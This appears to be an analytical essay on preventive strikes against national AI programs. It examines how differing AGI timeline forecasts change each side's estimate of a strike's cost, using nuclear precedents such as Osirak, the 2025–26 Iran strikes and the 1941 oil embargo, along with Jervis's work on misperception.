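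Those four months may or may not be enough for the attacker to overtake its rival. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China remains three to six months behind through 2028. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the current gap between the countries' best AI models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12–14 months. Today's gap may be a poor guide to the gap at the threshold. Still, all the current figures are shorter than the one-year delay at the bottom of the model's range, so even that delay would be long enough to reverse the expected order of arrival if the attacker's program escaped damage.

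### Early strikes

In the model, an early strike causes the longest delay. Well before the threshold, most of the chips the target will need have not been made, so damage to production can keep the target from ever getting them. The same damage causes much less delay near the threshold, when the target has already installed most of those chips.

The evidence that AGI is close is weakest at this early stage. The author finds it hard to imagine a government ordering something so extreme while it would still be most effective. Disagreement about what the delay is worth is also likely to be widest then, because few capabilities have been demonstrated that could bring a skeptical government and an alarmed one closer together. The target and the attacker's own allies may see the strike as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry.

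A government that expects the threshold in twenty years has little reason to want an early strike, though it has time for one. If it expects the threshold in two years, it may want to strike, but a strike would already be late by its own forecast.

Attacks on nuclear programs have raised the same difficulty. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime raids were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before any threat was imminent, when international law gives the attacker the least justification.

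### Osirak

The most disputed of these attacks took place in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French companies were building near Baghdad. Israel claimed the raid had set back Iraq's nuclear ambitions by at least a decade, according to USC Dornsife, and many Western officials came to see it as a success.

The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department intelligence assessment from August 1981, weeks after the raid, which called the setback temporary and warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. Later skeptics added that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. If Iraq had tried to do so illegally, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped sending fuel.

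In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reassesses the case using new Iraqi sources and explains that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a weapon. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the main nuclear site. Only the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

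The raid's defenders and critics may both be partly right. The raid probably delayed the plutonium route. But if Iraq had no weapons program beforehand, it had no planned bomb for the raid to delay, and the raid may have brought a bomb closer. That would make *d* negative in the formula. An attack on a commercial AI industry could also make *d* negative if its owners had no plan to build superintelligence and the government then decided that it needed one.

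*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) also explains why the results depend on how advanced the target is. A country in the early stages of research may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may have trouble finding foreign suppliers. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have invested too much to give up. American and Chinese AI programs are clearly at the advanced end, so the nuclear record suggests that a strike on either would cause a relatively short delay.

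### Iran in 2012 and 2025

In early 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which enough of its uranium enrichment would be deep underground that an Israeli attack could no longer do much damage. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued in the *New York Times* that Israel might be facing its last chance to strike. American officials thought they had longer because they had heavier bombs and were watching for a decision to build a weapon, while Israel was worried about Iran's ability to build one.

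The dispute was partly about forecasts, but the last useful date to attack also depended on who would attack. Israel did not attack that year. When it did, in June 2025, it still could not destroy the buried plant at Fordow without American help, as the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* pointed out. The United States then bombed the plant. The two governments still disagreed about how urgent the danger was. According to Lawfare, American agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, while Israeli officials argued that its program had reached a critical threshold.

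Estimates of the setback also differed. Within days, news organizations reported that a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. In early July, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it was one to two years, probably closer to two. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* traced the difference to disagreement over what had happened to the facilities, the uranium stockpile and the underground infrastructure.

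Some of the gap may have come from people measuring different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry takes much longer than making one bomb from surviving material. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports the American estimates for a single bomb. Before the June 2025 attacks, analysts thought Iran could build one in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take about nine months to a year, which implies a delay of three to nine months. In May 2026, after two months of a second and larger war, the estimate was still nine months to a year, partly because the new American strikes had concentrated on conventional military targets.

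The main reason for caution is about 440 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 60%, that inspectors have been unable to locate with certainty. With further enrichment it would be enough for ten bombs. Even so, the estimate could be too short. Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters that although knowledge can't be bombed, "know-how certainly can be destroyed". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argues that the first round of attacks had largely neutralized the program, and that the second was aimed mostly at what remained. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) reports that experts considered the key sites badly damaged but were still worried about the uranium. Both assessments can be true if Iran has lost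 most of its nuclear industry but could still build a few weapons quickly.

All these figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not whether it will decide to. American agencies had long believed that Iran stopped designing warheads in 2003. By July 2026, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), they believed that its new supreme leader wanted a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. Nobody knows whether he would have wanted one without the attacks. But if the attacks changed Iran's intentions, Iran could get a bomb sooner than it otherwise would have, even though each step now takes longer.

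Outsiders still know little about Iran's recovery. The newsletter Tuzara Post's *President Trump Just Got Handed a Warning from Israel* (2026) reports that inspectors could enter only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the most recent reporting period. In November 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported Israeli concern about how quickly Iran was moving its military and nuclear infrastructure underground.

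Estimating a delay to an AI program would be harder still. Nuclear analysts know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires. An AI company can also copy its models onto drives, which are far easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium.

### Errors about both the delay and the date

When two governments disagree about both how long the delay would last and when the threshold will be reached, the effects of the two disagreements can multiply. The table below shows how many percentage points a strike would take off the target's chance of reaching the threshold first. It uses the race-position formula for a target with an expected lead of six months, with the spread *s* again set at a quarter of the time remaining.

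| Delay | Threshold in 2 years | Threshold in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 2 |
| 12 months | 68 | 8 |
| 5 years | 84 | 36 |

Suppose A believes its strike has delayed B by three months and expects the threshold in twenty years, so it puts B's loss at 2 points. B believes the delay is a year and expects the threshold in two years, so it puts its loss at 68 points, or 34 times as much. B's figure would have been about seven and a half times A's if they had agreed on three months and disagreed only about the timeline, and four times A's if they had shared A's timeline and disagreed only about the delay.

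The errors can also partly cancel. If A thought the delay was a year and B thought it was three months, A's figure would be 8 points and B's would be 15. The two governments might then seem close to agreement, although they disagreed about both the damage and the future of AI.

Where the delay falls in the model's range of one to five years matters more to a government with a long timeline. For a target that expects the threshold in two years, a one-year delay already removes most of its chance of arriving first, and a five-year delay lowers that chance by only 16 more percentage points. On the twenty-year timeline, a one-year delay lowers the chance by 8 points and a five-year delay lowers it by 36.

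The delay a government should expect from a strike also depends on when it expects AGI. If a strike destroys chips but leaves production intact, new chips will make up for the loss long before a distant threshold, so a government with a long timeline has reason to expect a short delay. The long timeline and the short delay both reduce its estimate of the harm. If the strike damages production, the delay is longer when the threshold is far off, which partly offsets the effect of the long timeline.

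B can correct its estimate as it rebuilds, but A may have to decide whether to strike again before it knows how much B has recovered.

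## How far apart timeline forecasts are

The two-year and twenty-year timelines in the worked examples are round numbers, but published forecasts are at least as far apart. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel put AGI at 2050. That November, a group of forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Some of the gap is due to the groups forecasting different milestones, but they also have very different expectations about how AI will develop.

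### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

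The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, but people who quote it often leave that condition out. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, there is a one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance, the probability of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, and the date with even odds is around 2057. The question is also about when panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in how it had handled one.

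One AI Futures Project milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A third, *top-expert-dominating AI*, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

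These forecasts have moved quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

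Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

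The companies also expect AI to take over more of their research soon. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in October that he expects AGI in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

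| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours, with 80% success | 2030 |
| Same panel, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same software tasks | 2028 |
| Same panel, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as defined by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Same panel, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, as defined by the panel | 2047, if before 2100 |
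| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

### Definitions and expectations

The panel's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, but they don't expect AGI until 2050. The choice of milestone therefore changes the forecast date by twenty years, even with the same forecasters. A government could decide that AI capable of these software tasks was enough to threaten its security, even though it wouldn't be AGI.

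Comparing different forecasters on similar milestones gives a gap of about the same size. The closest match to the panel's AGI is top-expert-dominating AI, which requires more ability because the system must beat the best experts, not just the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues think it could well arrive before 2028, about twenty-two years before the panel's median date for AGI. The difference in required ability can't explain that gap, because a harder milestone should have a later date.

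Other differences between the forecasts could explain part of the gap. The panel's AGI must be on sale at a reasonable price, but a company might keep its best system to itself. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They had also seen METR's findings, which did not exist when the panel answered. If we guess that these differences account for five years, the other seventeen or so come from different expectations about roughly the same event.

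The two groups are much closer on software. Kokotajlo's April forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, the same year in which the superforecasters expected the eight-hour tasks, which are surely the easier milestone. They disagree mainly about what happens next. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect automated coders to speed up AI research, so that the later milestones follow quickly. The panel's experts expect AGI about twenty years after AI can reliably do eight-hour software tasks. The choice of threshold hardly matters to someone who expects a sudden acceleration, because all the milestones would come at about the same time.

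Two governments could therefore agree about how good AI is at programming today, and even how good it will be next year, but still disagree by decades about when the balance of power will change. This disagreement greatly affects how much they think a delay is worth. For a target that has a six-month lead and is delayed by six months, the race-position formula gives a loss of about 48 percentage points if the threshold is a year away, but only about 3 if it is in 2050.

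Some forecasts are too vague to compare. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes an annual AI report, ended his predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction. Hassabis does define it, but he has also proposed an unusual test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself. An AI that could automate most office work might still fail this test.

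Individual experts are also uncertain about their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A government that consulted only one expert would still have to plan for a wide range of dates.

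### Which forecasters have done better

Recent results favor people with shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

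But eighteen months of results mostly test predictions about the next few milestones, where the groups disagree least. They provide much less evidence about whether progress will continue from there to AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may have changed their minds since. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none of the forecasts seem especially reliable. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward again in early 2026.

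The strongest recent case for slower timelines is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts had predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable figures, while the November forecasts depend heavily on Anthropic. Both sides may therefore be right about the companies they studied.

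Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the acceleration is clear only if unreleased models are included. A foreign government that tracked only public models would therefore see a slower trend than Anthropic's staff see, unless it also had very good intelligence on the unreleased ones.

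### What Washington and Beijing believe

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have published a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. Outsiders have to infer official beliefs from documents, speeches and spending, and different parts of each government give different impressions.

American AI companies have the shortest timelines. American leaders talk more about the stakes than about dates. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests how much he thinks AI matters but not when he expects anyone to win. He has also rejected calls for a slowdown, which he might do because he thinks the threshold is close and wants to get there first, or because he thinks the danger is remote.

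Official American vocabulary has also become a poor guide to timeline forecasts. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. A Chinese analyst who counted references to superintelligence in American documents would find a huge increase that autumn, but would be wrong to read it as a change in anyone's forecast.

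Congress and its advisers have taken AGI more literally. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The defense authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The act shows that legislators wanted the military to study AGI, but not that commanders expect it by any particular date.

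China is often described as more skeptical. Delaney claims that influential people there are more inclined to doubt language models, though he gives no survey or other figures. He warns that China might therefore keep working on other designs and be taken by surprise if American companies succeeded with the existing one.

Chinese policy documents fit Delaney's description, at least on the surface. They mostly emphasize diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targeted 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government's 2025 work report listed embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, among the industries of the future. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to direct AI toward practical applications. The Chinese military's 2019 white paper forecast "intelligent warfare", but this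 refers to AI in weapons and command systems and doesn't require AGI.

China also appears to be in no hurry. Rendall and colleagues see no sign that it is publicly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story that China is racing almost entirely to American-linked sources. The AI Futures Project had predicted that by mid-2026 the Communist Party would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the project concluded that this had apparently not happened, but said that it was not an expert on China.

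None of this shows that Chinese leaders have long timelines. Spreading AI through factories and hospitals makes sense whether AGI is two or thirty years away, especially for a country that can't buy enough advanced chips to compete at the frontier. If Beijing expected AGI soon but thought it could catch up by copying American models, its public plans might look much the same.

Some leaders of Chinese companies also do not fit the contrast between the two countries. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only the beginning of a path to superintelligence. Many American experts are at least as skeptical as the influential Chinese figures Delaney discusses. A company founder and a minister in the same country may disagree more about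 timelines than the two countries' ministers do.

### Stated and revealed timelines

Even a clear official forecast would be weak evidence of what its author believed. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Anthropic could face legal penalties for a false statement to investors, which makes its securities filing more credible than an interview. But the filing's phrase "may imminently meet" commits the company to very little, and a company about to sell shares benefits if buyers expect rapid progress. Governments also have reasons to misstate a forecast, especially when trying to deter or bargain with a rival.

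Actions can reveal more if they would be a mistake on the other timeline. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's leaders expect AGI within two years. If those leaders then take a step that they would be twice as likely to take if they expected a short timeline as a long one, the analyst should raise the estimate to 46%. If the step is ten times as likely, the estimate should rise to 81%.

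Subsidies for chip factories and power stations are weak evidence that a government expects AGI soon, because it would want both anyway. Chip factory subsidies are even mild evidence that it expects a longer wait, since a factory takes years to build. Taking chips away from paying customers and giving them to a single research project would be much stronger evidence of short timelines, because the government would be giving up income now for something that, on a long timeline, it could get later at a lower price. Forcing competing companies to merge their research would be similar evidence. So would sudden secrecy about work that companies used to publish, although companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons.

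By this standard, the public record doesn't show either government acting as though AGI is imminent. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected a decisive contest within two years would have good reason to keep those chips at home. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

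We still can't tell from the export decisions when the US government expects AGI. Nvidia lobbies for sales, and some officials think China will remain dependent on American technology if it can keep buying it. A president who shared Fearon's doubts about the stakes might also allow the sales despite expecting AGI soon. Secret programs make forecasts even harder to infer, because a government that expected AGI soon would have the strongest reason to hide its work.

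### American estimates of the first Soviet bomb

American intelligence on the Soviet atomic bomb shows how wrong a government can be about a rival's progress, even when it knows the technology works. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950, and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, about ten months before the CIA's earliest date and almost four years before its most probable one.

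The agency repeated the dates in a memorandum of September 20, 1949, three weeks after the test. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris, and Truman announced the test on September 23. The analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could get, and they didn't know how much its spies had learned from the Manhattan Project.

The error would have mattered to anyone considering a preventive attack. An American planner who trusted the CIA in July 1948 would have thought that the United States had at least two years, and probably five, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. It had less than fourteen months. A decade later, Americans made the opposite error and greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. A planner who trusted those estimates would have thought the threat was much more urgent than it was.

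Americans with access to the same secrets also disagreed about how soon another country could build an atomic bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first American test.

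## When the attacker thinks a strike minor and the target thinks it decisive

State A expects the threshold in twenty years and State B expects it in two. This is one of four ways to pair a long or short timeline with an attacker and a target. The table covers all four for a strike that delays a target with a six-month lead by six months. Under the race-position formula, that strike was worth 34 points on the short timeline and 4 on the long one. Each figure is how many percentage points a government thinks the strike has taken off the target's chance of reaching the threshold first.

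| | Target expects the threshold in 2 years | Target expects the threshold in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker expects it in 2 years** | Attacker: 34. Target: 34. Both think the strike is grave. | Attacker: 34. Target: 4. Only the attacker thinks it is grave. |
| **Attacker expects it in 20 years** | Attacker: 4. Target: 34. Only the target thinks it is grave. | Attacker: 4. Target: 4. Both think it is a costly nuisance. |

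When both sides expect the threshold in two years, a strike is extremely dangerous, and the attacker knows it. The attacker will strike only if it is prepared for the target's response to a 34-point loss, so a threat to retaliate has a good chance of deterring it. When both expect the threshold in twenty years, they can treat the strike as serious industrial sabotage and argue about sanctions and compensation. Either pair might still blunder into war, for example by disagreeing about how long the delay will last, but not because of different timelines.

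A and B belong in the bottom left of the table. The opposite mismatch, in the top right, causes different problems.

### Why A would attack at all

If A thinks six months of delay are worth 4 points of a distant prize, it seems odd for A to risk a war over them. A government with a long timeline that attacks a data center probably has some other purpose. It may want to punish B for an unrelated offense, knock out computers that B's armed forces use, or send a warning of the kind that Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to put on an agreed escalation ladder. The delay to AI research would then be a side effect that A's planners may never have tried to estimate.

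The lost months are by far the most important consequence of the strike for B, so its leaders will naturally consider the delay first when they ask why A attacked.

### Proportionate replies to different losses

A expects B to retaliate and prepares for a response in proportion to a 4-point loss. B's government may also want to respond in proportion, but it thinks it has lost 34 points, so its response would be more than eight times as severe as the one A prepared for.

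Both governments could accept it as fair if B set A's program back by six months, because B's expected lead would be six months again and its chance of arriving first would return to its old level on either timeline. But B may not be able to reach A's program, or may not trust its own estimate of the delay. If it attacks refineries or naval bases instead, it must decide how many are worth six months of AI progress, which depends on its timeline.

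Suppose that A and B agree on the value of everything outside AI and measure it in the same points. Each follows a rule of doing exactly as much harm as it has suffered. B destroys refineries worth 34 points and considers the matter closed. A believes that its first strike did 4 points of damage and that it has now suffered 34, so it does another 30 to even the score. B thought the score was already even, so it sees this as an unprovoked attack and does 30 points of damage in return. By A's count, it is now 30 points behind again. The exchange can go on indefinitely because the two governments will always differ by 30 points about the first strike.

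Real governments don't tally harm this carefully, and they usually stop fighting when they are exhausted or frightened. But in this example the fighting continues even though neither side is vindictive. It will end only if one side accepts a settlement it considers unfair.

B could try to prevent this by announcing beforehand that it would treat an attack on its data centers as an attack on its vital interests, but A might not believe the warning. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Deterrence and Perception* that a threat to go to war can be credible as a response to a major provocation but not to a minor insult. Because A thinks the provocation is minor, it has reason to dismiss the warning as a bluff.

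### What B infers about A's aims

After the strike, B's leaders must judge whether A wants to dominate the world or has a more limited aim. They can't observe A's aims, but they can revise their beliefs by asking how likely a state with each aim would have been to attack. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising beliefs in this way.

Imagine 100 states that looked just like A before the strike. B's intelligence service thought there was a 20% chance that A wanted dominance, so 20 of the 100 want dominance and 80 have limited aims. Suppose half of those 20 would carry out a strike like this one, which makes 10 attackers.

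B also needs to know how many of the other 80 states, which have limited aims, would attack. If B assumes that A valued the six months as B does, it will think such states would almost never do something so provocative. If 5% of them would, or 4 states, then 10 of the 14 attackers want dominance, and B should now think there is a 71% chance that A does.

Suppose instead that B realizes A has a long timeline and thought the strike was minor. States with limited aims are more willing to carry out a strike they think is minor, so say 25% of them would attack. That makes 20 attackers with limited aims and 10 that want dominance, so the chance that A wants dominance is 33%.

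In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given", the first calculation is:

P(dominance | strike) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

Changing 0.05 to 0.25 gives 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. B has the same evidence and initial suspicion in both cases, but it reaches a different conclusion because it has changed its mind about how much A valued the months.

If B can't tell which timeline A has and considers them equally likely, it should average 5% and 25% to get 15%. That makes 12 attackers with limited aims and a 45% chance that A wants dominance. The possibility that A has a long timeline therefore makes a large difference to B's estimate even when B isn't sure of it.

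In the other case, a state that wants dominance but expects the threshold in twenty years also has less reason to attack for a six-month delay, which the earlier assumption overlooked. If only 30% of such states would attack, they make up 6 of the 26 attackers, or 23%. B already put the probability that A wanted dominance at 20%, so the strike would have given B almost no new evidence about A's aims.

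If B misjudges A, it does so by assuming that A shares its forecast. But B could be right about A, since a state that wants dominance might have a short timeline and pretend to have a long one. Even the 33% figure means that the strike should make B more suspicious.

B might still respond harshly if it saw only a 33% chance that A wants dominance. A harsh response is a mistake if A's aims are limited, and a mild one is a mistake if A wants dominance. At 71%, B should respond harshly unless the first mistake is at least two and a half times as bad as the second. At 33%, it should do so only if the second mistake is more than twice as bad as the first. A government that thinks it could lose its place in the world within two years will probably think the second mistake is that much worse. Convincing B that A has a long timeline might therefore not prevent a harsh response, although it would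 help if B was undecided.

### Jervis on misperception

Jervis described both sides of this misunderstanding long before strikes on data centers were a concern. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* sets out fourteen hypotheses about how decision-makers misread other states.

The attacker, A, may wrongly assume that the target, B, understands that a strike was meant to be minor. Governments that aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume that others can see them, and officials who have spent a long time on a plan tend to think its message is obvious. During the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain tried to limit which targets they bombed. Each knew its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly thought that the other side understood them too. Their bombers were also less accurate than they realized,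 so neither side knew how much damage it was doing outside the limits. A could also do more damage than it realized if it aimed at a military server hall and hit a cluster of chips that was training B's best model.

Others apply to B. A state that has suffered harm tends to believe the harm was the purpose of the action. It may know that a rival is on the opposing team and still find it hard to see that the rival is "playing an entirely different game". Jervis thinks this is especially hard when the game seems vital to the state, as the race to AGI does to B.

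The last hypothesis is close to the Bayesian argument. People often treat evidence as proof of their own theory when it fits another theory just as well. When German ships moved toward Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic, and thought the ships' course confirmed it. An invasion fleet would have taken the same course at first. B's leaders may likewise see the ruined data center as proof that A wants dominance, although a state that only wanted to punish them could also have destroyed it.

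Jervis suggested that governments appoint devil's advocates, ideally people who believe the unpopular view they are defending. B could ask a skeptic about AGI to explain the strike as A's government might have seen it. This would take little effort compared with a war, although officials who have just lost six months might not welcome the skeptic's view.

The evidence for these hypotheses is too limited to rely on them heavily. Jervis supported them mainly with historical examples, which show that the errors occur but not how often. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thinks states are more likely to overestimate one another's hostility than to underestimate it, but he acknowledges that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations and know little about how accurate perceptions are when relations go well.

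Jervis also thought that misjudging what a rival values was probably a less important cause of failed deterrence than misjudging whether a threat was credible. It is usually easier to work out what would hurt another state. A government would obviously hate to lose its capital, for example, but the value of six months of AI progress is harder to judge because it depends on events that haven't happened. A's misjudgment of that value also makes it doubt B's threat, so the two errors are hard to separate in this case.

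### The oil embargo of 1941

The American oil embargo of 1941 is a useful comparison because it put Japan on a deadline that many of the officials behind the embargo had not intended. It is also unusually well documented. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that few fateful decisions in history are as well recorded as Japan's decision to fight.

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Sumner Welles (1941) recorded in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* that on July 24 President Roosevelt reminded Japan's ambassador that the United States had allowed oil exports to Japan for more than two years. Two days later Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. The order put all trade and financial dealings involving Japanese interests under government control (White House, 1941) but didn't forbid them. *Time* noted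 that trade could continue through plenty of official loopholes. On August 1 Roosevelt banned exports of motor fuel and aviation oil but only limited other petroleum products to their usual pre-war quantities, as the United Press Association reported in *Embargo on Oil*.

According to the blog Giddy Minds (2022), Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought harsh sanctions on Japan were too provocative, while Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau wanted more pressure. Roosevelt and his cabinet expected to sell Japan some oil after a delay, deciding case by case. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* adds that Roosevelt feared Japan would see a complete cutoff as equivalent to an act of war.

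Japan still got almost no oil, because it needed licenses and the committee responsible for them didn't issue any. Welles reported to Roosevelt that the committee was holding applications without acting on them, and asked what policy it should follow (*The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*). Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated the committee. He wanted a "bullet-proof freeze" and claimed that it would not provoke war. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안 2024), a Korean study, summarizes the two standard explanations. The historian Anderson blames bureaucratic confusion, and the historian Utley blames Acheson for acting on his own. Both think Roosevelt meant some oil to keep flowing.

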